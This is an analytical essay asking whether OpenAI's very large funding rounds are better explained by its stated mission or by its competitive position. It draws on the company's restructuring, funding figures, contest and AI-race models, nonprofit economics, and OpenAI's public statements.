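# OpenAI's need for very large investment: its mission or its competitive position?

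## The investment to be explained and the two explanations

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our structure* states the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The company says it needs very large sums to carry out this mission, and in March 2026 it closed a funding round of $122 billion. It also sells subscriptions and software services in a market where rivals such as Google, Anthropic and Meta spend heavily too. Either its mission or its competitive position could therefore explain why it needs the money, and the question is which explains it better.

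### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no products or revenue. In a post arguing for a new corporate structure, OpenAI (2024) recalled that the founders had believed progress would come mainly from the ideas of top researchers and that supercomputers mattered less. If that had been right, a lab could have run on donations. Donors gave OpenAI $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google added computing credits and discounts.

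That belief didn't last, because OpenAI's researchers came to think that the most advanced systems would keep needing more compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI models. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI, far more than it could hope to get in donations. It therefore set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and offered investors and employees a share of the profits up to a limit, with the rest going to the nonprofit. The limit was high; TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after the investment had returned $1 billion. This "capped-profit" arrangement lasted until 2025.

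Products came next. OpenAI says it built its first product in 2020 because, to raise more capital, it had to show that the technology could earn revenue before AGI arrived. ChatGPT followed in 2022. On this account, OpenAI went into business to pay for research it already wanted to do, though its motive may have changed since.

The present structure dates from 28 October 2025, when the board's chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that OpenAI had finished reorganising its ownership. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against the interests of shareholders and others. The reorganisation also removed the profit caps. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, from the AI policy publication Transformer,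 reports that every shareholder now holds ordinary equity that grows in proportion to the company's value.

At that point the Foundation held 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%. In a joint announcement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion, treating every claim that could convert into shares as already converted. Either valuation implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

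The Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI Group but controls it, because it alone has special voting rights, which let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. The two boards also began with nearly the same members, with seven of the Foundation's eight directors sitting on both.

The Foundation's wealth now depends on the company's share price. When new investors bought in at a higher price in February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion and counted the gain as more money for philanthropy. Because a higher market value increases the budget of the charity that controls OpenAI, the company's mission and market position are harder to tell apart than they were in 2015.

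### The money

The table below lists the main sums. Those up to 2019 come from OpenAI's 2024 post. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) is the source for the October 2024 and March 2025 rounds, and OpenAI (2026) announced the March 2026 round. The last row is based on press reports from October to December 2026.

| Date | Who provided it | Amount | Valuation of the company |
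|---|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | Donors to the nonprofit | About $137 million in cash | None (a gift buys no shares) |
| 2019 | First investors in the for-profit company | Over $100 million | – |
| 2019 | Microsoft | $1 billion | – |
| October 2024 | Investors | $6.6 billion | $157 billion post-money |
| March 2025 | Investors | $40 billion | $300 billion post-money |
| March 2026 | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | $122 billion in committed capital | $852 billion post-money |
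| Since September 2026, still open in December | MGX, Coatue and others expected | $30 billion sought at first, then up to $20 billion; about $11 billion raised so far; deadline extended | $1.25 trillion pre-money |

These figures don't include all the money OpenAI has raised. Microsoft, for example, has joined at least four of its rounds, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. But the growth is still clear, since the March 2026 round was about 120 times Microsoft's 2019 investment and about twelve times what OpenAI once thought it would need to build AGI.

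The March round illustrates two terms in the table. A pre-money valuation is the price that investors and the company agree on for the business before new investment, and a post-money valuation adds that investment. In February OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of the round, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. By the end of March other investors had added $12 billion, including more than $3 billion from individuals who invested through their banks. The full $122 billion brought the post-money valuation to the announced $852 billion. Investors in the round bought about 14% of the company. An existing owner who held 26% beforehand and bought nothing would then have held about 22% of a more valuable business.

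Committed capital is money that investors have agreed to provide. Part of it may arrive later, or only if the company meets certain conditions, so OpenAI did not have the full $122 billion in its bank account on 31 March. By contrast, investors wired the $11 billion in the last row on 6 November, according to Deutscher, who was relaying Bloomberg.

That last round has gone badly by OpenAI's standards. In September, the company set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. After some investors objected to the price, the valuation fell to $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). A week later, the fundraising target fell to about $20 billion after some investors cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull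 back*). The Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit the rest. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays that report, including a financial adviser's remark that not one wealthy client had shown interest.

24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated a figure of $15 billion in mid-November from a social media post about a CNBC report. The Financial Times figure of $11 billion is the better one to use because it is later, draws on six people familiar with the fundraising, and agrees with what Bloomberg had reported about the wired funds.

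Even so, OpenAI's valuation is almost one and a half times that of the March round, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). It rose 47%, from $852 billion including the money raised in March to $1.25 trillion before the new investment.

The autumn also shows that the amount a company raises is a poor measure of what it needs, because it depends both on what the company wants and on what investors will give at a price the company can accept. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's plans became a third cheaper in October. Its target fell because investors became less willing to invest. In earlier years, the amount raised probably overstated the need. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, points out that OpenAI had little trouble raising more than it aimed for after ChatGPT appeared.

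### What "need" can mean

The claim that OpenAI needs this money can mean at least four things, and it's easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

OpenAI's need for investment can mean the money required to build AGI. The $10 billion estimate of 2019 was a need of this kind. The amount depends on how much compute it takes to train a system that capable and how many attempts fail first. A lab with no rivals would still need this money. Nobody can say what the total is, and OpenAI has made it harder to estimate by changing the target. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had learned to see its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". Unlike a single system, a continuous objective has no total cost, even in principle, only a rate of spending.

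The money needed to match rivals, by contrast, depends on what those rivals do. Frontier labs are companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. If one of them doubles its spending on data centres, a lab that wants to keep up with it has to find more money too, even though AGI is no further away than before.

OpenAI also needs money to serve its users, because running a trained model to answer questions, known as inference, uses compute for every answer. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it has 1.2 billion weekly users and that nearly 100 million of them pay, so about eleven in twelve do not. This need grows as the service becomes more popular, and it can be larger than the research need. OpenAI's arrangement with Nvidia, announced alongside the February investment, covers three gigawatts of computing capacity for inference and two for training. (A gigawatt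 is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) One would expect an organisation trying to spread the benefits of AI to give a billion people cheap or free access, but one would expect the same of an organisation trying to hold the largest share of a new market.

Last, OpenAI may need money to cover its losses. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay. This overlaps with the other needs, because a loss is the part of spending on research, service and everything else that revenue doesn't cover. Adding it to those needs would count the same dollars twice. But covering losses can become a separate need once a company has signed long contracts. According to Deutscher, The Information reported in July that OpenAI had more than $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments. A company with obligations that large has to find cash to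 stay in business, whatever it originally wanted the chips for.

These meanings don't correspond exactly to mission and competition. A company could want to build AGI purely for profit, or try to match its rivals because it sincerely fears what they would do with AGI if they built it first.

### Three explanations, and what it takes to be the better one

The mission explanation is that OpenAI's stated purpose requires the money, whatever the company's market position. The competitive explanation is that OpenAI needs the money to keep up with or lead its rivals, whatever its stated purpose.

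The two explanations differ on what would happen if OpenAI lost its rivals or its mission. If every other frontier lab shut down, the mission explanation implies that AGI would cost about as much as before and OpenAI would keep raising money, perhaps with less hurry, while the competitive explanation implies that most of the need for investment would disappear. If the rivals stayed and OpenAI gave up its mission but kept its products and staff, the competitive explanation implies that it would raise the same sums on the same schedule, while the mission explanation implies that it would no longer have a reason to raise them.

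A third explanation combines the two. OpenAI holds that its mission requires it to be at the frontier, and rivals' spending determines how much that costs. On this account, OpenAI would need less money without rivals, though it would still have to pay for AGI, and it would have no reason to be at the frontier without the mission. The weak point is the claim that the mission requires this position. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's charter in an argument for holding the company to its charitable duties. Under the charter, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others reach the same outcome, so someone could accept the mission in full and still ask why OpenAI has to be one of the leaders.

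OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could believe in the mission completely, and the competitive explanation for the investment could still be right if the company would have raised just as much without that belief.

The better explanation should account for the amount, timing and form of the investment. It should explain why the amount is $122 billion when OpenAI once expected $10 billion to be enough. The figure might have risen because researchers learned that AGI needs more compute than they had thought, or because other companies began to spend more. These could both have happened, which is one reason the amount alone does little to show which explanation is better.

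The timing of OpenAI's fundraising can help to separate the two explanations. Jumps that follow technical findings favour the mission, while jumps that follow competitors' actions favour competition. Some rounds may follow neither. Dina, citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI has pitched the current round to investors as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing, and a company can raise money opportunistically simply because it thinks the terms are good.

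Both explanations have difficulty accounting for the form of the investment. If the purpose is to benefit all of humanity, it needs explaining why shareholders have uncapped returns and why a cloud company and a chip maker are among the largest investors. Supporters of the competitive explanation have to say why a company concerned only with its position would leave a nonprofit with the power to dismiss its whole board.

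Both explanations can also be stretched to fit anything. "Benefits all of humanity" is so broad that OpenAI could describe almost any expense as serving it, and almost anything a company buys might help it against a competitor. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless the explanation also rules something out, such as a round OpenAI would not have raised or terms it would have refused. The combined explanation is the most vulnerable to this problem, because evidence that doesn't fit one motive can be attributed to the other. It is useful only if there are cases where neither the mission alone nor competition alone would correctly predict the amount, timing or form of the investment.

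## What theory predicts: would a mission-driven organisation still compete?

The combined explanation depends on an argument that starts with OpenAI's mission and ends with OpenAI competing:

1. An organisation has to be at the frontier of AI to influence how AGI affects humanity.
2. What rivals spend determines what a place at the frontier costs.
3. So the mission requires OpenAI to match its rivals' spending.

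If this argument is sound, an organisation that cared only about its mission would still compete hard, so we couldn't judge OpenAI's sincerity from the fact that it competes. The argument's first two claims are partly true, but the third follows from them only if we also assume that being at the frontier does enough good to justify what it takes to stay there.

### Influence without the frontier

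OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument for competing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He wants a "race to the top", in which a lab shows that it can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies start to compete on safety. This makes commercial success part of the mission, since rivals are unlikely to copy a careful lab that is failing.

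Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects this reasoning. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that each American company believes it must get there first because no other company would deploy the technology morally. They can't all be right. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Others try to influence the labs by checking what they do. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, and explained why in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

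These alternatives are weaker than they look. Evaluators can see inside a lab only if the lab agrees or a government forces it to. LawZero's public funding is about one six-hundredth of OpenAI's March funding round, and Bengio concedes that staff at the frontier labs have far more information and resources than outsiders do. So a frontier lab plausibly has some influence that nobody else has. But that doesn't show that OpenAI has to be in the lead, because a lab slightly behind the leader could also publish safety research, advise governments and show that careful development pays.

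### How far rivals set the price

More spending by rivals makes the frontier more expensive to reach, though probably not dollar for dollar. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. A lab with better ideas can therefore keep up with one that has more chips. But researchers need chips to find and test those ideas, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

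Returns to compute may also diminish. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace at a given level of capability. In that model, a lab that cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its compute takes 22 months instead of 18 to get through the most important stretch of AI development. The numbers are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a lab could spend much less than the leader and reach the same capabilities only a few months later.

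What the rivals are buying also matters. Gan divides a lab's compute between serving customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. If Google doubles the compute it uses to serve customers, chips may become scarcer for everyone, but the extra compute doesn't advance the frontier of capabilities. OpenAI would have to match that spending to keep its market share, but not to keep up in research.

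### A simple contest

A small model shows when a lab should match its rivals. It is an illustration, and none of its numbers are estimates.

Suppose that a lab spends s and its rivals together spend R. The lab's chance of leading is its share of the total, s/(s + R), a form that economists often use for contests. Leading is worth V to the lab, measured in the same units as the spending. Its expected gain is then

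V × s/(s + R) − s.

One more unit of spending raises the chance of leading by about R/(s + R)². The lab should keep spending until that improvement, multiplied by V, is worth exactly the one unit it costs. This happens when (s + R)² = VR, so the best amount to spend is

s = √(VR) − R.

When R is as large as V or larger, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the lab should stay out.

| Value of leading (V) | Rivals' spending (R) | Best spending (s) | Chance of leading |
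|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 225 | 75 | 25% |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

When rivals raise their spending from 25 to 100, the lab should raise its own from 75 to 100, even though leading is worth no more than before. The argument from mission to competition needs this pattern, but it holds only until rivals spend a quarter of V. Beyond that, the lab should spend less as rivals spend more, and at 400 it should give up. "Match your rivals" is therefore good advice, for a charity or a business, only while the prize is large compared with the cost of competing for it.

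The formula is the same whatever V consists of. A lab that expects 400 in profit and a lab that expects to do 400 worth of good will spend the same amount and react to a rival in the same way. How much OpenAI spends therefore can't reveal its motive, and neither can the fact that it spends more when Google does.

The motives do differ in what changes V. For a profit-seeking lab, V is the profit that goes to the leader. For a mission-driven lab, V is how much better things would turn out if it led instead of a rival. Suppose a mission-driven lab values its own success at 1,000 and a careless rival's at 600. Then V is 400, and the lab should spend 100 if its rivals spend 100. If the rival is nearly as careful as the lab, so that its success would be worth 900, V drops to 100 and the lab should spend nothing. In line with this, OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a careful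 project that comes close to AGI first. The profit-seeking lab would still spend 100, because a careful rival takes its customers just as a careless one does.

This is difficult to use as a test. A lab has to judge for itself how careful its rivals are, and its staff and investors would rather hear that the rivals are reckless. If every company is convinced that only it can be trusted, as Bengio says, then V stays high for all of them whatever they do. An outsider would find it very hard to tell that conviction from ambition.

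Each unit spent also counts as a full unit of cost in the model. That is reasonable for donations, which could have done good elsewhere, but less so for money from investors who would otherwise have bought shares in another company. If a mission-driven lab thinks each dollar from investors costs the world only 25 cents, its best spending becomes √(4VR) − R. With V and R both at 100, that is 100 again instead of zero. So a lab with easy access to investment might in good faith go on competing with a rival it trusts.

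### When racing is itself dangerous

A lab that wants AGI to benefit everyone also has to consider the danger the race creates. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of this danger, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

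A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, and winning matters more to it when e is higher. But it is also more likely to cause a disaster when it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en). If that number is more than 1, teams choose full safety. With two teams and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% when e = 1, 50% when e = 0.5, and zero when e = 0.25.

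Enmity (e) plays the same role here as V did in the contest. A firm that cares only about its profits gains nothing from either a rival's success or a disaster, so its e is 1. A mission-driven team that trusts its rival has an e close to 0 and takes every precaution. But if it thinks its rival's success would be terrible, its e is also 1, and it skips the same precautions as the profit-seeking firm. In this model, a lab's sincerity improves safety only if the lab also trusts someone else to succeed.

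The number of teams also affects the risk. With e at 0.25, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result by a different argument: when more firms divide the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. The argument that a mission gives a lab reason to compete leaves out the harm of adding a competitor. People who start a lab to make AGI safer should therefore subtract that harm from the good they expect to do.

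In that second model, once there are enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. A firm could therefore spend heavily on AGI while thinking that developing it is a bad idea.

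Some experimental evidence suggests that position in a race changes behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Companies may not behave like people in a simplified game, but the result fits the worry that a lab's values may count for less once it is losing.

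### Slowing down together

If racing is dangerous, a mission-driven lab could slow down on its own or try to get everyone to slow down, instead of matching its rivals.

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves little. Three profit-seeking labs share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. They race through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Those two figures come from a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used as a worked example. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. This supports OpenAI's case, because it implies that a lab can't fulfil its mission simply by dropping out.

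In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals should slow down too if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. Gan finds that if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the commercial prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, but speed up when it is small. Theory therefore doesn't settle what would happen if OpenAI held back.

A common spending limit is much more attractive. In the simple contest, two labs that both value leading at 400 will each spend 100 and have an even chance of winning, but they would have the same chance if each spent 10. If the labs could agree on a limit, OpenAI and its rivals would need less money to compete.

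Whether labs can agree to hold back depends partly on how dangerous the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing can't last, since at least one firm would do better by holding back. In between, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about losses to society. There should therefore be a range of risks at which a mission-driven lab holds back and a purely commercial one doesn't.

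*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler version of the threshold. Let W be how good it is to win and D how bad a disaster would be. If nobody else is building, a player prefers to stay paused whenever the chance of disaster is above W/(W + D). The threshold is 10% when a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% when it is ninety-nine times as bad. An organisation acting for humanity should use a very large D because it counts everyone's losses, while an investor who thinks only about a shareholding can lose no more than the shareholding. But according to the post, each side still wants to build if it expects the other to. Pausing works only if both can check that the other has stopped.

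Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman was among the industry leaders who supported it. This support is weak evidence about motives, because a commercial lab would also welcome industry-wide rules. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may want such rules because common limits relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

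A firm can have a commercial reason to delay even when its rivals do not. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense. A lab would give stronger evidence that its mission guides it by accepting a limit that made it lose its competitive position and getting nothing in return.

### What nonprofit status does to incentives

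OpenAI began as a nonprofit and a nonprofit still controls it. Economists' explanation of why anyone would choose that form centres on its ban on distributing profits, which means a nonprofit can earn a surplus but can't pay it out to owners or employees. The economist Edward Glaeser, citing Henry Hansmann's work among others, explains that this ban can make it easier for an organisation to commit to not cheating donors, customers and workers. Donors, for example, often can't check what happens to their money, but they have some protection if nobody at the organisation can legally pocket it.

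*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns this idea into a model. An entrepreneur sells something whose quality can't be fully specified in a contract, and after the sale can cut costs in ways that also lower the quality. An entrepreneur who can't take the profits home has less reason to do this. Patrick Warren explains in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* that such profits have to be spent on something the entrepreneur values less, so the entrepreneur will sacrifice less to get them. Customers understand this and will pay more to a nonprofit, so even a completely selfish entrepreneur may choose to run one.

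"AGI that benefits all of humanity" is very hard to specify in a contract. The theory therefore fits OpenAI's choice to start as a nonprofit in 2015, when it had to persuade donors and researchers to trust it. The theory also implies that this choice is poor evidence of unselfishness.

The ban on distributing profits also does not stop an organisation from wanting to be big or to come first. It makes profit less attractive but does not reduce the value of prestige and influence. In the contest model, it shrinks only the part of V that people could have taken home as money. One would therefore expect a nonprofit lab to put less into a product whose only reward is profit, though it might put just as much into having the best model.

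In any case, the ban no longer covers most of OpenAI, whose shareholders other than the Foundation can now earn unlimited returns.

### Amoral drift

These returns are the subject of *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. It borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies lose their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by dropping those commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell. Boards anticipate this and drop the commitments before a bidder can. Many directors also wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise profit.

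OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by limiting shareholders' power. The chapter argues that the danger comes instead from what it calls "superstakeholders". These are the small number of skilled researchers an AI lab depends on and the few companies that can supply it with enough compute. The lab can't afford to pay them fully in cash, so it pays partly in shares. They then want the lab to maximise its profits as much as any shareholder does, and unlike an ordinary shareholder they can cripple it by leaving.

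OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. They could sell their shares at prices that valued the company at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in February 2024. Between those sales, the nonprofit board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, after employees threatened to quit and Microsoft promised them jobs. Such pressure may have grown since, because Amazon and Nvidia are now large shareholders as well as suppliers of compute.

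One weakness in the argument is its account of Altman's return, which the chapter itself describes as speculation. Employees who threatened to resign might have backed him because they wanted to protect their shares, thought the board had behaved badly, or believed he was the best person to carry out the mission. The threat alone doesn't show which of these motives they had.

In other European industries, companies owned by foundations are fairly common, and the research the chapter reviews finds them relatively profitable and apparently valuable to society. So a charitable owner and a competitive business can coexist for a long time. This is a partial answer at best, because the same research suggests that it helps to keep the foundation's directors somewhat separate from the company's managers, and OpenAI's two boards began with nearly the same members.

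A lab could try to pay people in ways that don't encourage it to pursue profit. The chapter discusses shares that depend on meeting safety targets, and debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. But safety is hard to measure, some dangers appear long after a three-year bonus period ends, and few investors want to buy such debt. The chapter concludes that corporate governance probably can't solve the problem.

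If drift is real, OpenAI's reason for needing money may have changed. A lab might at first raise money because its mission requires compute. It issues shares to attract investors and staff. The shareholders then want growth, which requires more compute and another funding round. Spending rises smoothly throughout, and V can come to stand for profit without anyone announcing the change. The mission could therefore explain the $1 billion in 2019 without explaining the $122 billion in 2026.

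### Where the explanations part

The useful evidence comes from cases where a rival's character, a rival's progress or the terms of the investment should matter. The explanations predict the same result for the first three observations in the table below and different results for the last four.

| Observation | Mission explanation | Competitive explanation | Combined explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
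| OpenAI needs far more than it first estimated | Expected if AGI turns out to need more compute | Expected if rivals spend more | Expected in either case |
| OpenAI sells products and seeks high revenue | Expected, to pay for research | Expected | Expected |
| OpenAI supports limits that bind every lab | Expected | Expected, since its relative position stays the same | Expected |
| Fundraising follows rivals' spending more closely than technical findings | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
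| Rivals fall far behind | OpenAI raises about as much, with less hurry | OpenAI raises much less | OpenAI raises less, but still enough to build AGI |
| An equally careful rival pulls ahead | OpenAI spends less or helps the rival | OpenAI spends more if it can still catch up | OpenAI spends less or helps the rival |
| Investors ask OpenAI to weaken the protections for its mission | OpenAI refuses and builds more slowly | OpenAI agrees if the price is good | OpenAI agrees only if it would otherwise lose its place at the frontier |

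## What OpenAI has said in public about why it needs money

OpenAI has given four main reasons for needing money: its mission, the cost of compute, its rivals' spending and demand from its users. Which one it puts first depends a good deal on its audience. The table below covers eight statements, three of which have not come up before: the post in which OpenAI (2019) introduced the capped-profit company, OpenAI's letter to California's attorney general (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025), and the five principles Altman (2026) set out for the company in *Our principles*. Only the letter has a named recipient, so the other audiences are guesses based on what OpenAI wrote about and asked for.

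| Statement | Likely audience | Sum | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding announcement, December 2015 | Researchers and the public | $1 billion pledged, with little of it to be spent soon | Mission, free of any need to earn a return |
| Charter, 2018 | Staff, other labs, policymakers | "Substantial resources" | Mission, which requires a place at the cutting edge |
| Capped-profit announcement, March 2019 | Investors and recruits | "Billions of dollars" | Cost of compute and staff |
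| Post on structure, December 2024 | Investors, regulators, critics | More than OpenAI had imagined | Cost of compute; rivals' spending |
| Letter, May 2025 | The state official who supervises charities | No figure for OpenAI, but several for its rivals | Cost of compute; rivals as a threat to the mission |
| Funding announcement, February 2026 | Customers and investors | $110 billion | User demand; leadership; mission |
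| Funding announcement, March 2026 | Investors | $122 billion | Advantage from compute; user demand; mission |
| Principles, April 2026 | The general public | "Huge amounts of compute", with no figure | Mission |

### From a "tiny fraction" to billions

When OpenAI started, its backers had pledged $1 billion, and it expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of that over the next few years. It didn't present money as a problem or mention keeping up with anyone's budget. The money was meant to keep the lab independent, because a lab with no financial obligations could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. The announcement was also partly a recruiting notice, and OpenAI hoped this would matter most "to the best in the field".

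By 2018 OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources". In 2019 it wrote that it had seen firsthand that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had therefore decided to grow much faster than planned. It said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Later that year Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called Microsoft's $1 billion petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need.

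In 2019, OpenAI's investors and employees all signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The paperwork began with warnings in large purple boxes. These terms could put investors off, so they are better evidence that OpenAI was sincere about its mission than the announcement on its blog.

But in the same announcement, OpenAI also said it could build the most value by working only on new technology and not on commercial products, and it hoped to leave the question of how to earn a return until after it had created safe AGI. It built its first product the following year. The plan may have been sincere, but anyone who relied on it to predict what OpenAI would do would have been wrong.

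### Working out the mission's cost from other companies' budgets

In December 2024, OpenAI explained why it wanted to replace its capped-profit company with one that could sell ordinary shares. It wrote that the hundreds of billions of dollars major companies were investing in AI "show what it will really take for OpenAI to continue pursuing the mission".

OpenAI infers the cost of its mission from what other companies spend, but doesn't explain why one follows from the other. One possible explanation is that the spending is evidence about the technology. If several well-informed companies have each concluded that advanced AI takes enormous amounts of compute, OpenAI can learn from them, much as an oil company learns from where others drill. AGI would always have been that expensive, and OpenAI would merely have learned this from its rivals' budgets, which would fit the mission explanation.

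The other reading is that rivals' spending creates the need by raising the price of staying at the frontier, which is the combined explanation. The word "show" suggests that OpenAI meant the spending as evidence, but its post also mentions its "pursuit of leadership in the field", and leadership costs more when others spend more.

The budgets are poor evidence of what AGI will cost. A large technology company buys chips to serve its cloud customers and run its existing products as well as to do research, and its budget reflects the profit it hopes to make. Microsoft was also building supercomputers to train OpenAI's models, so if OpenAI counted Microsoft among the "major companies", the budgets it cited to show that it needed more money included money already being spent on it.

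OpenAI could have made a better argument from its o-series models, which it described earlier in the post. These models, released in 2024, reason better when they use more compute to think before answering, and this gain adds to the gain from using more compute in training. Even a lab with no rivals would want more chips after discovering this. But OpenAI didn't estimate what the extra compute would cost, and it explained how much money the mission requires by pointing to other companies' investments.

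In the same post, OpenAI welcomed "vibrant competition" and suggested that its own example could inspire other organisations to advance the mission. If those companies are also advancing the mission, it is less clear why OpenAI has to match their spending.

### The argument made to a charity regulator

Five months later, OpenAI described its rivals very differently. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and two outside law firms answered for OpenAI. Because Bonta's office supervises charities, OpenAI had to show that raising money like a business served its charitable purpose, not just that it wanted to win a market.

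In the letter, OpenAI argued that for-profit companies with no charitable commitment were growing fast. Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Google had committed $75 billion. These companies were offering researchers high pay, and the cost of getting enough compute and data was rising. OpenAI wrote that unless it found a way to compete with them, "its ability to ensure beneficial AGI will be compromised".

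The company's lawyers told the regulator that OpenAI's mission depends on competing, and they measured the challenge by its competitors' budgets. This plainly combines the mission and competition explanations. It conflicts with the view that the mission would cost the same whatever OpenAI's rivals did.

The argument works only if the rivals would be bad stewards of AGI. OpenAI listed xAI, Meta and Google, and said that xAI lacks a charitable mission even though it is a public benefit corporation. The list omits Anthropic, which was also a frontier lab and whose chief executive uses safety to justify competing, much as OpenAI does. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would have no reason to raise more money to compete with a rival it trusted, and might have some reason to help that rival.

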